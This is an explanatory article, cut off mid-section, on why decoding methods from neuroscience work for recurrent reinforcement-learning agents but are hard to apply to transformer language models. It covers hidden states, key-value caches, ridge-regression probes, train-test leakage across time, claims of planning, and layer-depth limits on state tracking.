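# Why neuroscience methods for recurrent networks are hard to apply to large transformer language models

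## What is recorded in a recurrent network, and what in a transformer?

Recurrent neural networks and transformers are artificial neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a text or the moments of a walk through a maze. A recurrent network takes in one element at a time and carries a vector of fixed size, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the design used in most large language models today, processes the sequence in a stack of layers. In each layer, the computation for each element can use information from the elements before it.

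Neuroscientists now study small recurrent networks much as they study brains. They save the network's internal activity at every moment of a long run, then try to work out what that activity represents. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained simulated animals to forage in an arena called ForageWorld. A recurrent network of 512 units controlled each animal, and the researchers saved all 512 values at every time step to read the animal's location from them. This procedure does not carry over directly to language models, even though they now also run in decision-making loops, calling tools and acting on the results. Much of the difficulty comes from deciding what to record.

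### The hidden state of a recurrent network

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the recurrent update as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after the network has read it, and $f$ is a function whose weights stay fixed once training ends. Whatever the network will later need to know about its first $t$ inputs has to pass through $h_t$. There is no other route.

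The function $f$ can be very simple, but a simple one tends to overwrite every unit at every step, which makes it hard to hold on to a fact for long. The same paper introduced the remedy that researchers now call a gated recurrent unit, which is also what the ForageWorld animals had. Each unit $j$ computes two extra numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, from the current input and the previous hidden state. The reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into a proposed new value $\tilde{h}_j$. The update gate $z_j$ then mixes the old value with the proposal:

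$$h_j^{(t)} = z_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - z_j)\, \tilde{h}_j^{(t)}$$

Half of the unit's original value remains after about 69 steps if $z_j$ stays at 0.99, but after only one step if it stays at 0.5. Because each unit has its own gates, some units can follow fast changes while others hold a value for a long time. The gates mattered a good deal in practice, since Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result from a common ungated unit in preliminary experiments on translation.

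Whatever the details of $f$, recording the network yields one vector of the same length at every time step. A run of 10,000 steps in ForageWorld gives a table with 10,000 rows and 512 columns, and each row holds everything the network has carried forward up to that step.

### How neuroscientists decode

That table has the same form as a recording from a brain, with units in place of neurons, and neuroscientists already had a standard way of using such recordings, called decoding. *NeuroDecodeR*, a paper on a software package for decoding, describes it as a test of whether information about some variable is present in neural activity. The experimenter records the activity and the variable together, then fits a small model, called a decoder or probe, to predict the variable from the activity. The experimenter then checks the predictions on data that was not used to fit the model.

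*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin et al., 2020) includes an example from the rat hippocampus, a brain region whose activity varies with the animal's location. Electrodes recorded 46 neurons while rats chased rewards on a platform for 75 minutes. The researchers divided the recording into about 22,500 bins of 200 milliseconds and predicted the rat's x and y coordinates in each. Each prediction used activity from ten bins (the current one, four before and five after), so the main decoders took 460 numbers as input.

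With that many inputs, a decoder can easily learn the noise in its training data, so it has to be scored on held-out data. Glaser and colleagues fitted each decoder on 80% of the recording, chose its settings on another 10% and scored it on the remaining 10%. They rotated the division ten times and averaged the scores. The validation and test portions were unbroken stretches of time. This matters because neighbouring bins share much of the activity used to predict them, so a random shuffle would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

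The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a decoder no better than always guessing the average location. A linear decoder, which predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the inputs, reached 0.35. A long short-term memory network, which is a more complex, gated recurrent network, reached 0.62. Here the recurrent network is a tool for studying the rat's brain. Those neurons carried a fair amount of information about location that a weighted sum could not extract, so a low score from one decoder may be due to the decoder as much as to the brain. A high score does not establish what the neurons are for. Glaser and colleagues point out that a good decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, though nobody thinks the retina's function is to classify images.

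The recipe needs almost no change for a recurrent network. The experimenter replaces the spike counts with the hidden state $h_t$. The recording then covers every unit and has no measurement noise.

### One token through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Most current language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". From here on, "decoder" always has its unrelated neuroscience meaning of a small model that an experimenter fits to recorded activity.

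GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, is a convenient example because of its modest size. It has 12 layers, uses vectors of 768 numbers, and handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. A token is the unit of text in the model's input and output, often a word or part of one, and the model's vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The agent turned north", and follow the token "north". The model first looks the token up in a table and retrieves a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream at that token. Each of the 12 layers then adds something to it, in two stages, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

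$$x_i^{\text{mid},\,l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\big(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},\,l} + \text{FFN}^l\big(x_i^{\text{mid},\,l}\big)$$

The subscript $i$ is the token's place in the text and the superscript $l$ is the layer. $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens up to and including the $i$-th, as the layer below left them. (The equations leave out a rescaling step before each stage.)

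Attention, the first stage, is the only place where information moves between tokens. The model computes a query from the vector at "north", and a key and a value from the vector at every token so far, including "north". All of these are shorter vectors. The dot product of the query and each key measures how well they match and determines the weight on that key's token. The weights add up to 1, and a mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero. Attention averages the values using these weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at "north". GPT-2 small does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, with different learned maps. The feedforward block, the second stage, works on each token's vector separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

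After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them.

Each stage only adds a vector to the residual stream, so the final vector at "north" is the sum of 25 vectors: the embedding, 12 contributions from attention and 12 from the feedforward blocks. An experimenter can read the residual stream after any layer, and will find a different partial sum at each one.

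The layer equations describe a different process from the recurrent update, although they look similar, with $l$ in the role of $t$. Each layer has its own weights, the sequence of layers stops after the twelfth, and the next token starts again at the first layer with a new embedding. Pakniyat (2026) complains in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* that papers in control theory routinely confuse the fixed pass through the layers with the open-ended production of text.

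### The key-value cache

The model generates text by sampling a token, adding it to the end of the text, and running again. In practice, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer in a key-value cache, so each run computes only the new token's vectors instead of recomputing those of every earlier token.

Pakniyat proves that the shortcut is exact as long as the text fits within the model's limit. Adding a token at the end does not change the embeddings of the earlier tokens. In each layer, the mask stops the earlier tokens from attending to the new one, and every other operation treats each token separately, so the new token does not change the earlier tokens' vectors at any layer. The cache and the next token are therefore enough to determine the next prediction.

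A transformer's cache more or less fits the definition of a state, and several researchers have drawn the parallel with recurrent networks. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) uses the formula $(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is here the whole cache and $o_t$ is the final vector at the current token. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) goes further and defines a general recurrent network whose state is a matrix with $g(t)$ rows at step $t$. An ordinary recurrent network has $g(t) = 1$, while a transformer has $g(t) = t$, with one row for each token so far.

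So a transformer does have a state, but not the kind that the decoding recipe expects. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache (a key and a value of 768 numbers each, in 12 layers). After 1,000 tokens the cache holds about 18.4 million numbers, while the ForageWorld network's hidden state still has 512. A regression needs the same columns in every row, but the cache's row gets longer with every token. Old entries in the cache also never change. When a recurrent agent moves, the new hidden state replaces the old one, and information about the old location survives only if the network has kept a record of it. In a transformer, the vectors from the old location stay in the cache beside the new ones. Where a transformer keeps the current value of something that changes is a separate question.

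Oren and colleagues tested how much of the growing cache a model needs. They capped the cache in several language models with about 7 billion weights, at each step discarding the stored token that received the least attention. When the models only had to predict the text of books, a cache of one eighth of the full 4,096 tokens raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 0.4 points. Answering questions about details in long documents required about half of the full cache. For much ordinary prediction, then, a transformer behaves as though its memory were bounded. An agent that has to remember where it last saw water is probably closer to the question-answering case.

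### More than one ordering

In a recurrent agent like the ForageWorld agent, each step of the environment brings one observation, which causes one update of the hidden state. Recurrent networks can have several layers, but this one had a single recurrent layer. Vaswani and colleagues saw this alignment between positions in the sequence and steps of computation as a weakness, because it forces the network to process a long input one element at a time. A transformer reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens can process them all together, layer by layer, so the order of the tokens no longer matches the order of the computation. When it generates text, it produces one token per pass.

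Pakniyat gives a language model three separate indices: the layer, the token-generation step, and the number of switches between writing text and waiting for an external tool. The number of switches increases irregularly, because the model generates tokens until one triggers a tool call, then pauses until the tool's output has been added to the text.

The instruction "save the activity at every time step" is ambiguous for an agent built on a transformer language model. The agent might use 40 tokens for one move and 300 for the next, with 12 layers or many more at each token. The experimenter could read the last token of each observation, the token that names the chosen action, or an average over all the tokens in between. Each choice gives a different table, and the architecture doesn't single out any of them as the counterpart of $h_t$.

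### Two meanings of "position"

The term "position encoding" causes confusion because it has two unrelated meanings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it for the way the hidden state represents the animal's location in its arena. In the transformer literature, "positional encoding" is a signal that marks a token's position in the text. Transformers need this signal because attention is a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its items, and they have no recurrence to supply that order. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sines and cosines of the token's index, at wavelengths from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector instead. Newer models usually use rotary encoding, which applies the position information to the queries and keys inside attention and does not change the residual stream at the embedding layer (Zhang, Zhang and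 colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

Below, "location" means where an agent is in its environment, and "token position" means a token's index in the text. The two can be correlated. If an agent drifts steadily away from its starting point, its distance from the start rises with token position. A decoder that seems to recover location from a model like GPT-2 small could then be recovering only token position, which the model receives with its input.

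A transformer has no single fixed-size vector that it updates once per time step, so before decoding, the experimenter must decide which layers and tokens to read. Saving a large model's activations at every layer and every token of a long episode also takes far more storage and computation than saving one short vector per step.

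## How is location decoded from a recurrent agent?

The ForageWorld study shows the whole procedure in a simple case, because its network has a single recurrent layer, which leaves little doubt about what to record. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded location from the hidden state to learn how their simulated animals navigate an arena that is mostly out of sight, and whether the animals plan ahead.

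### The arena and the agent

ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 tiles, which the researchers built by modifying Craftax, a game-like test environment for reinforcement learning (training by reward). The agent starts at the centre and sees a window of 9 by 11 tiles around itself, about 1% of the arena. It eats cows, which wander out from fixed points. A patch runs short of cows once the agent has eaten there, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Lakes provide unlimited water, and predators chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight.

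The reward depends only on the agent's levels of health, food, drink and energy. It is 0.5 per time step while all four are above 5, and 0.2 less for each one below 5. An episode can last 100,000 steps but usually ends earlier, when the agent dies. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena with different patches, so the network cannot store a map in its weights and has to rely on its hidden state.

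At each step, a feedforward layer encodes the view together with the agent's levels and possessions, and passes the result to the gated recurrent layer of 512 units. Two output heads take the hidden state as input. One gives the probabilities of the possible actions and the other estimates future reward. Training the network, which has about 6.5 million weights, for 3 billion time steps took one to two days on a single graphics processor. The task requires memory, since agents without the recurrent layer often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

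After training the agent, the researchers froze its weights and ran it in arenas it had not encountered. At every time step, they logged the hidden state, the action, the agent's true location and about thirty other variables, such as the distance to the nearest predator.

### Ridge regression from hidden state to location

The decoder's target is the agent's displacement from its starting point, $Y = (\Delta x, \Delta y)$, measured in tiles. For every time offset $\Delta t$ the researchers fitted a separate linear decoder,

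$$f(h_t) = A h_t + b$$

where $A$ is a matrix with 2 rows and 512 columns and $b$ is a pair of numbers. At $\Delta t = 0$ the decoder estimates where the agent is now. At $\Delta t = -50$ it estimates where the agent was 50 steps ago, and at $\Delta t = 50$ where it will be 50 steps later. The input is the single hidden state $h_t$ in every case.

Fitting means choosing the 1,026 numbers in $A$ and $b$ that minimise

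$$L_{\Delta t}(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(Y^{i}_{t+\Delta t} - f(h^{i}_t)\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error over the $N$ training steps. The second penalizes large weights, with strength $\alpha$. Regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. Simmons-Edler and colleagues needed the penalty because some units stay inactive for entire episodes. If a unit is always at zero, its weight has no effect on the predictions, so the data cannot determine that weight.

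The solution shows how the penalty helps. Let $H$ be the table of hidden states, with $N$ rows and 512 columns, and let $Y$ now stand for the matching table of displacements. After subtracting the average of each column, the best weights are

$$A^{\top} = (H^{\top}H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^{\top} Y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A silent unit puts a row and a column of zeros into $H^{\top}H$, which then has no inverse. Adding $\alpha$ along the diagonal restores the inverse and gives the silent unit a weight of zero. The matrix to invert is always 512 by 512, however long the recording is. A co-author of the study, Berg (2025), in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, gives this as a reason for preferring ridge regression to kernel methods. Those can fit curved relationships, but they require inverting a matrix with one row for every time step.

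### Splitting the episode by time

The researchers fitted each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%, pooling many episodes. Berg's thesis shows what goes wrong without this procedure, in a version of the agent that uses a long short-term memory network instead of the gated recurrent unit.

Berg first took one episode and randomly split its time steps into training and test sets. The decoder located the agent almost perfectly within 10 steps of the present and was still very accurate 1,000 steps into the future. We would not expect an agent's memory to determine its location that far ahead. Berg traced the result to the same kind of leak between training and test data that the rat study avoided by testing on unbroken stretches of time. Only hidden states close together in time are similar, so each one works as a timestamp. A decoder can learn which location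 goes with which time and interpolate between the training steps.

Pooling 30 episodes made this harder, because the agent is in different locations at the same time step in different episodes. The error rose, but at offsets of 1,000 steps it was still below the expected chance level. The error at long offsets rose to chance only when Berg also split each episode chronologically.

The score is the root-mean-square error, in tiles. Chance level is the agent's average displacement, which is roughly the error of a decoder that always predicts the starting point. With the corrected procedure, the error of Berg's decoder levelled off at about 10 tiles, which he calls moderate accuracy, and stayed below chance for offsets of up to about 100 steps in either direction.

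### What the decoders found

In the main study, Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the agent's location relative to its starting point better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Accuracy improved during training. A single decoder also worked across many arenas, which the researchers attribute to all arenas having the same grid size and a constant north.

Coordinates with a fixed reference point, such as the starting point, are called allocentric. The researchers also tried egocentric coordinates, which are measured relative to the agent, but the decoder did no better than chance on these.

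The researchers made some of the networks sparse by removing the connections with the smallest weights, starting partway through training. They aimed to remove 90% of all connections, which is within the range they cite for biological brains. The sparse agents performed about as well as the dense ones. Their location was moderately easier to decode, possibly because a sparse network concentrates information about location in fewer units.

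All of these results depended on one feature of the training. The researchers had added a third output head, which had to report the agent's current location $p_t$ relative to its starting point, and they penalised the squared error of its estimate $\hat{p}_t$:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Researchers call such an added objective an auxiliary loss. The agent does not receive its location as an input, so to reduce this loss the network has to keep track of its own movements, which in animals is called path integration. The researchers gave the auxiliary loss a weight of 0.025 in the total loss, chosen from several candidates to balance task performance against how well the network encoded location.

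A decoder fitted later at $\Delta t = 0$ performs nearly the same task as the third head, so its success is unsurprising. Agents trained without the auxiliary loss provide a more informative test, and in them decoding fell to chance for both past and future locations. Berg found the same in his version of the agent.

Agents trained without the auxiliary loss still foraged, and the way they moved hardly changed, though they did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. A recurrent agent can therefore have a working memory, and behave sensibly with it, even when a linear decoder cannot recover its location. The location might still be encoded in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, which Berg leaves to future work with kernel methods. Simmons-Edler and colleagues present the agents' planning-like behaviour as having emerged without an explicit model of the world, but they trained the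 network to encode location, so the location code, at least, did not emerge from the reward alone.

### Agents trained without a location loss

Two earlier studies suggest that the auxiliary loss is not always necessary. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes from colour images. They divided each maze into 50 to 135 locations and fitted a linear classifier to predict the agent's location from its internal activity. The classifier did not affect the agent's training.

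They compared several designs, including a feedforward agent with no memory and an agent with a long short-term memory layer. A third design had two such layers, received its own velocity, last action and last reward as extra inputs, and learned to predict the depth of the scene in front of it. The table gives the decoding accuracy for the best-performing agent of each design.

| Maze | Possible locations | Feedforward | Recurrent | Recurrent, with extra inputs and depth prediction |
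|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 50 | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 135 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, changing goal | 50 | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, changing goal | 135 | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped, changing goal | 77 | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

Location was decoded correctly 64.3% of the time from the feedforward agent, which has no memory, far above the 2% expected from guessing at random among 50 locations. The maze kept the same layout in every episode, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the network's weights had stored which views belong to which places. The feedforward score indicates how much of the location a single image reveals, so it is a useful baseline for the recurrent agents. In the small maze with a fixed goal, memory added about 24 percentage points. In the two rectangular mazes with changing goals, it added almost nothing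 unless the agent also had the extra inputs and the depth objective.

The plain recurrent agent had no auxiliary loss, yet its location was easy to decode in three of the five mazes. The contrast with ForageWorld probably comes from the environments. A distinctive view is enough to identify a place in a maze that never changes. ForageWorld's arenas are newly generated, and a lake looks much the same wherever it is, so the agent can only know its distance from the start by keeping track of its movements.

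The I-shaped maze also shows that better navigation need not come with better decoding. The agent with the depth objective earned more reward there than the plain recurrent agent, but its location was harder to decode. Opposite arms of that maze look almost alike, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that an agent can treat them as the same, so it doesn't need to represent its exact location.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with even less help. The agents had no vision and had to reach a given point in simulated houses they had never entered. Training rewarded them for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, with no auxiliary loss and no training signal about maps. They reached the goal in about 95% of episodes, largely by following walls.

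However, the agent received its location and heading relative to the start as inputs at every step, so it did not have to learn its location without supervision, and decoding its current location from its memory would have shown very little. Wijmans and colleagues instead looked for information about walls, which the agent did not receive. A linear classifier could detect from the memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision, though the agent had no collision sensor.

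They also trained a larger, nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory at the end of an episode, marking where an agent could and could not walk within 2.5 metres of its path. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%. As a control, they fed the inputs from the same paths to a network with random weights and trained a decoder on its memory. That decoder's plans overlapped the true ones by 12.5%. Both decoders could learn what houses generally look like, so the difference is due to what the agent had learned to store.

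To test whether the memory was useful for navigation, the researchers copied one agent's final memory into a second agent and trained the second to reach the same goal from the same starting point. The second agent scored 85.0% on path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first, and took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. When the second agent started with an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, it scored about 13 points lower. The copied memory thus held spatial information that the second agent could use to navigate.

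The result did not clearly extend to agents that could see. With a depth camera, the floor plan decoded from the trained agent's memory was slightly worse than the one decoded from an untrained network's memory by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by another measure of accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent with vision can succeed by simpler means, and that training therefore does not lead it to build a map.

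In these studies, whether location can be decoded depends on what the task demands, what the agent receives as input and what the training rewards. A recurrent network can store the agent's location in its hidden state, but it will not necessarily do so.

### Does a decodable future location show planning?

In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the decoding of future location "a strong indicator of planning". They argue that the network's hidden state predicts where the agent will be 50 to 100 steps later, although the network had no training objective for planning.

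A decoder that extracts only the agent's current location will have some success at predicting future locations, because an agent that is in the north-east corner now will probably still be in the north-east ten steps later, whether or not it has a plan. This effect should be strong in ForageWorld, since skilled agents sleep on about 26% of time steps and cannot move while asleep.

Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that the agent is typically 20 tiles from its starting point, and that the hidden state gives its current location with an error of 10 tiles but contains nothing about its intentions. The decoder does roughly best by predicting that the agent will stay where it is. If the agent typically moves $m$ tiles during the offset, and the two errors are independent, the total error is $\sqrt{10^2 + m^2}$. The decoder beats the chance level of 20 tiles until $m$ reaches about 17 tiles,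 which could take dozens of steps for an agent that sleeps and lingers in food patches.

The displacement baseline does not rule this out. It ignores the hidden state, so beating it shows only that the hidden state contains some information about where the agent will be. To find evidence of a plan, one would have to compare the decoder with a prediction from the agent's true current location, heading and last few moves, and check whether the hidden state adds anything.

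Decoding the displacement between where the agent is now and where it was or will be removes the current location from the problem. Berg did this for the sparse agent trained with the location loss. The error was indistinguishable from chance for most offsets, though the hidden state contained a little information about where the agent had come from over the last 20 steps. The egocentric result in the main study was also at chance, which also suggests that the decoder relied on current location. In the main result, location was decodable over about the same span into the past and the future, as one would expect if the decoder used current location and the agent moved slowly.

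The auxiliary loss concerned only the current location, but future locations also could not be decoded from agents without it. These agents still foraged with much the same movements. If the decoder had been detecting a plan that the agent used to choose its route, some of that plan should still have been decodable. More likely, future locations could be decoded from the agents with the loss because their current location could be decoded.

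Wijmans and colleagues ran a comparable test on their blind agents. They decoded the displacement between the agent's present location and its past and future locations, and estimated chance by training other decoders on memories from unrelated episodes. The decoders worked well for past locations, with an average error of 1.0 metre for the location 100 steps earlier, against 3.2 metres by chance. They predicted future locations better than chance at 10 steps, but not at longer range. Even the short-range success could come from the agent's heading and the goal's coordinates, which the agent received at every step.

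These results do not rule out planning in the ForageWorld agents. The network computes its next action from the hidden state, so the hidden state must contain information about the agent's next move. Yet Berg's linear decoder recovered almost no information about future movements, so it may also have missed a plan.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also studied the agents' behaviour. They analysed 7,978 occasions on which five agents returned to a food patch, looking at the situation 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents favoured patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and they tended to avoid those where they had met predators. Such choices require memory. But as the researchers write in their 2026 account, an agent heading for food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple heuristic, and these are very hard to tell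 apart from behaviour alone. Their case for planning therefore relies heavily on the decoding, which is open to the objections above.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists stricter criteria for emergent planning in recurrent agents that push boxes to targets. The decoder has to do substantially better than an appropriate baseline and predict several future steps, not just the next action. The agent should also refine its plan over successive rounds of internal computation, and revise it when the route turns out to be blocked or inferior. Researchers could test the last criterion in ForageWorld by putting an obstacle on the agent's likely route and checking whether the decoded future location shifts as soon as the obstacle comes into view, before the agent turns. The current evidence for a memory of location in the hidden state is much stronger than the evidence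 for a plan.

### What the procedure relies on

Much of this work was easy because the hidden state is one vector of fixed size, updated once per step of the environment. The blind agents had three recurrent layers, each with two vectors of 512 numbers, but Wijmans and colleagues could simply join all six into one vector of 3,072 numbers.

Because the agent's state has a fixed size, the same matrix $A$ works at the tenth step of an episode and the fifty-thousandth. Researchers can also pool episodes of any length, and Berg showed that pooling is necessary for a valid score. The state updates once per step, so an offset of $\Delta t = 50$ always means 50 steps in the arena, whereas 50 tokens of a language model's text don't correspond to any particular amount of movement.

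Simmons-Edler and colleagues require only an internal state that varies over time, so they consider transformers suitable too. But a recurrent network has a further advantage when decoding fails. The ForageWorld agent has no memory outside its hidden state, so when the location loss was absent and the decoder found nothing, the only remaining question was whether a more flexible decoder would have done better. If decoding failed at one layer and one token in a transformer, we would still have to search every other layer and every earlier token.

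## Where does a transformer keep track of a changing state?

In April 2026, Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggested applying their neuroscience tools to transformers next, because the tools' "sole requirement" is an internal state that varies over time.

A transformer meets the literal requirement because its activations differ from token to token. But the decoding in ForageWorld also relied on the hidden state being the agent's only memory. Whether any part of a transformer plays the same role depends on how the model computes a changing quantity from its input.

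### Fixed and growing memory

A recurrent network has to select what to keep as the input arrives, because its hidden state has limited room. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, use a counting argument to show how tight this limit is. Suppose the hidden state has $D$ units and each stores a number with $b$ bits. It can then take at most $2^{Db}$ different values. If two inputs leave the network in the same hidden state, its later outputs will be the same for both. A task that calls for $M$ different outputs therefore needs $2^{Db} \ge M$, or

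$$D \ge \frac{\log_2 M}{b}$$

One of Feng and colleagues' tasks is to evaluate an arithmetic expression of length $n$ in writing, one operation at a time. The first line of the solution repeats most of the expression, so the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with $n$. They let the number of bits per unit, $b$, grow as $\log n$, so a recurrent network's hidden state needs at least on the order of $n/\log n$ units. A transformer can look back at the expression as it writes, and they prove that five layers of a fixed width are enough for any chosen $n$.

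We can make the same count for ForageWorld. If each of the 512 units stores a 32-bit number, the hidden state holds 16,384 bits. A move in one of four directions takes 2 bits, so the network could store at most 8,192 moves exactly, while an episode can last 100,000 steps. The agent's location takes far less room, since 14 bits can identify any one of the arena's 9,216 tiles. A recurrent agent that needs its exact location late in a long episode therefore has to update it along the way, because it can't store all its moves and add them up at the end.

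A transformer is under no such pressure as long as the episode fits within its token limit. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that it can often put off selecting what matters until it needs the information. The paper's example is the latch problem from the 1990s, in which a network has to hold on to one bit from early in a sequence across a long gap. This was hard enough for recurrent networks that it helped motivate the long short-term memory network, but it is trivial for a transformer because attention can go back to the early token. Mozer and colleagues think transformers succeed as often as they do partly because they can replace tracking with this kind of retrieval. The model may therefore not represent the agent's current location anywhere until it needs it.

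### Adding up moves on demand

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line and moves +1, +1, −1, +1. A recurrent unit can add each move to its previous value, so it holds 1, then 2, then 1, and finally 2.

A transformer can compute the final sum, 2, in one layer without first working out the earlier sums. An attention head that gives equal weight to the four moves returns their average, 0.5, and the feedforward block multiplies that by the number of moves, 4. In their proofs, Feng and colleagues construct attention heads that average over only the earlier tokens that meet some condition, such as being a move, and feedforward blocks that multiply two numbers. To get the count, they use another head that computes the fraction of tokens that meet the condition. If the four moves are scattered among 10 tokens, the fraction is 0.4, and multiplying it by the token position, 10, gives 4.

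A layer has the same weights at every token, so it may well compute the sum of the moves so far at each move, but it doesn't have to. The head's query depends on the current token, so the head can average the moves at a token where the location matters, perhaps the last one before an action, and attend to something else at the other tokens. A decoder fitted to the vectors at the moves would then find no location, even though the model has the correct location whenever it chooses an action.

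Even when the sum is present at every token, it doesn't have to work like a recurrent state. In the example, the transformer computes the 2 at the fourth move from the four moves, not from the 1 at the third move. If an experimenter changed that 1 to a 5, a recurrent network would end up at 6, while the transformer would still end up at 2.

Turns make the problem harder. Suppose the agent starts facing north, can only move forward or turn on the spot, and takes the actions forward, left, forward, forward, right, forward. The direction of each "forward" move depends on the agent's heading, which depends on all the earlier turns. One layer can compute the heading at each "forward" token by adding up those turns, much as it added up moves on the line. The headings are north, west, west and north, which the feedforward block can convert into the displacements (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0,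 1). Only a later layer can average these displacements to get (−0.5, 0.5), then multiply by 4 to get the location (−2, 2). An experimenter who looked only at the first layer would therefore find headings spread over many tokens, but no location.

Walls are another complication, because a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. An agent that starts against a wall at tile 0 and moves −1, −1, +1 ends up at tile 1, though its moves add up to −1. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that two layers are enough to track the agent's position in a straight corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor and the sequence of moves. The construction finds the agent's most recent contact with a wall and adds up the moves since then, but it needs a feedforward block whose width grows with the number of moves.

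An empty rectangular room is no harder than a corridor, because each of the two coordinates can be treated as its own corridor. The proof does not cover obstacles in the middle of the room, such as ForageWorld's lakes. In ForageWorld, however, the agent sees its surroundings at each step. If the model can tell from the view whether a move succeeded, it can ignore the blocked moves and add up the rest.

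### Why a step-by-step state runs out of layers

These examples were easy because the model could collect the relevant information from many tokens at once. Other quantities seem to require one update after another, in the recurrent form $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state after the $t$-th input $x_t$.

Mozer and colleagues argue that a transformer can make only a limited number of such updates. Suppose layer 5 finishes computing the state $s_{t-1}$ at token $t-1$. Attention in each layer reads the layer below's output at earlier tokens, so token $t$ can first read this state in layer 6. The new state $s_t$ is then available after layer 6 at the earliest, and $s_{t+1}$ after layer 7. Each update moves the state up at least one layer, so GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, could make only about 12 updates.

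The count applies to each variable separately. Mozer and colleagues note that a model can split its state into parts and update them independently. If it follows two characters in a story, an update when one moves doesn't have to use up depth for the other. This doesn't help with tracking an agent's own location, which changes at nearly every step.

Even before a transformer runs out of layers, the lower layers at later tokens cannot read a result that first appears in a higher layer. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised on footwear for a river bank, then answered that the man would very likely find a cash machine there. An earlier experiment by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun on a smaller Google model suggests why. The vector at "bank" mixed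 both meanings in the lower layers and settled on the river only in higher layers. When the model processed the question about the cash machine, its lower layers had access only to the mixture. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often, but they attribute the mistake to the architecture.

Information can return from the top of the network to the bottom only through the token that the model samples and reads on its next pass. One choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits, which would be just enough for a location in ForageWorld. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain of thought, sends information back this way repeatedly. Feng and colleagues describe the effect as a computation whose depth grows with the number of tokens written. They also trained transformers on four tasks, two mathematical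 and two that require building up a table of partial results. Models that had to give the answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained to write the intermediate steps learned all four tasks.

A language-model agent may keep track of its location in its own text, for example by writing its coordinates after every move, but that doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing to think of a number between 1 and 100 and let the user guess it. The model chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it replied that its number was lower.

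### Shortcuts through many updates

The depth argument assumes that the model computes every intermediate state. Mozer and colleagues concede that this is often unnecessary, because a long chain of updates may be equivalent to a single function $g$ that the model can compute directly from the inputs. With three inputs, for example, this means

$$f(f(f(s_0, x_1), x_2), x_3) = g(s_0, x_1, x_2, x_3)$$

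The sum of moves is a simple case. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of updates. They prove that whenever the state has finitely many possible values and follows a fixed rule, there is a shortcut whose number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the number of updates.

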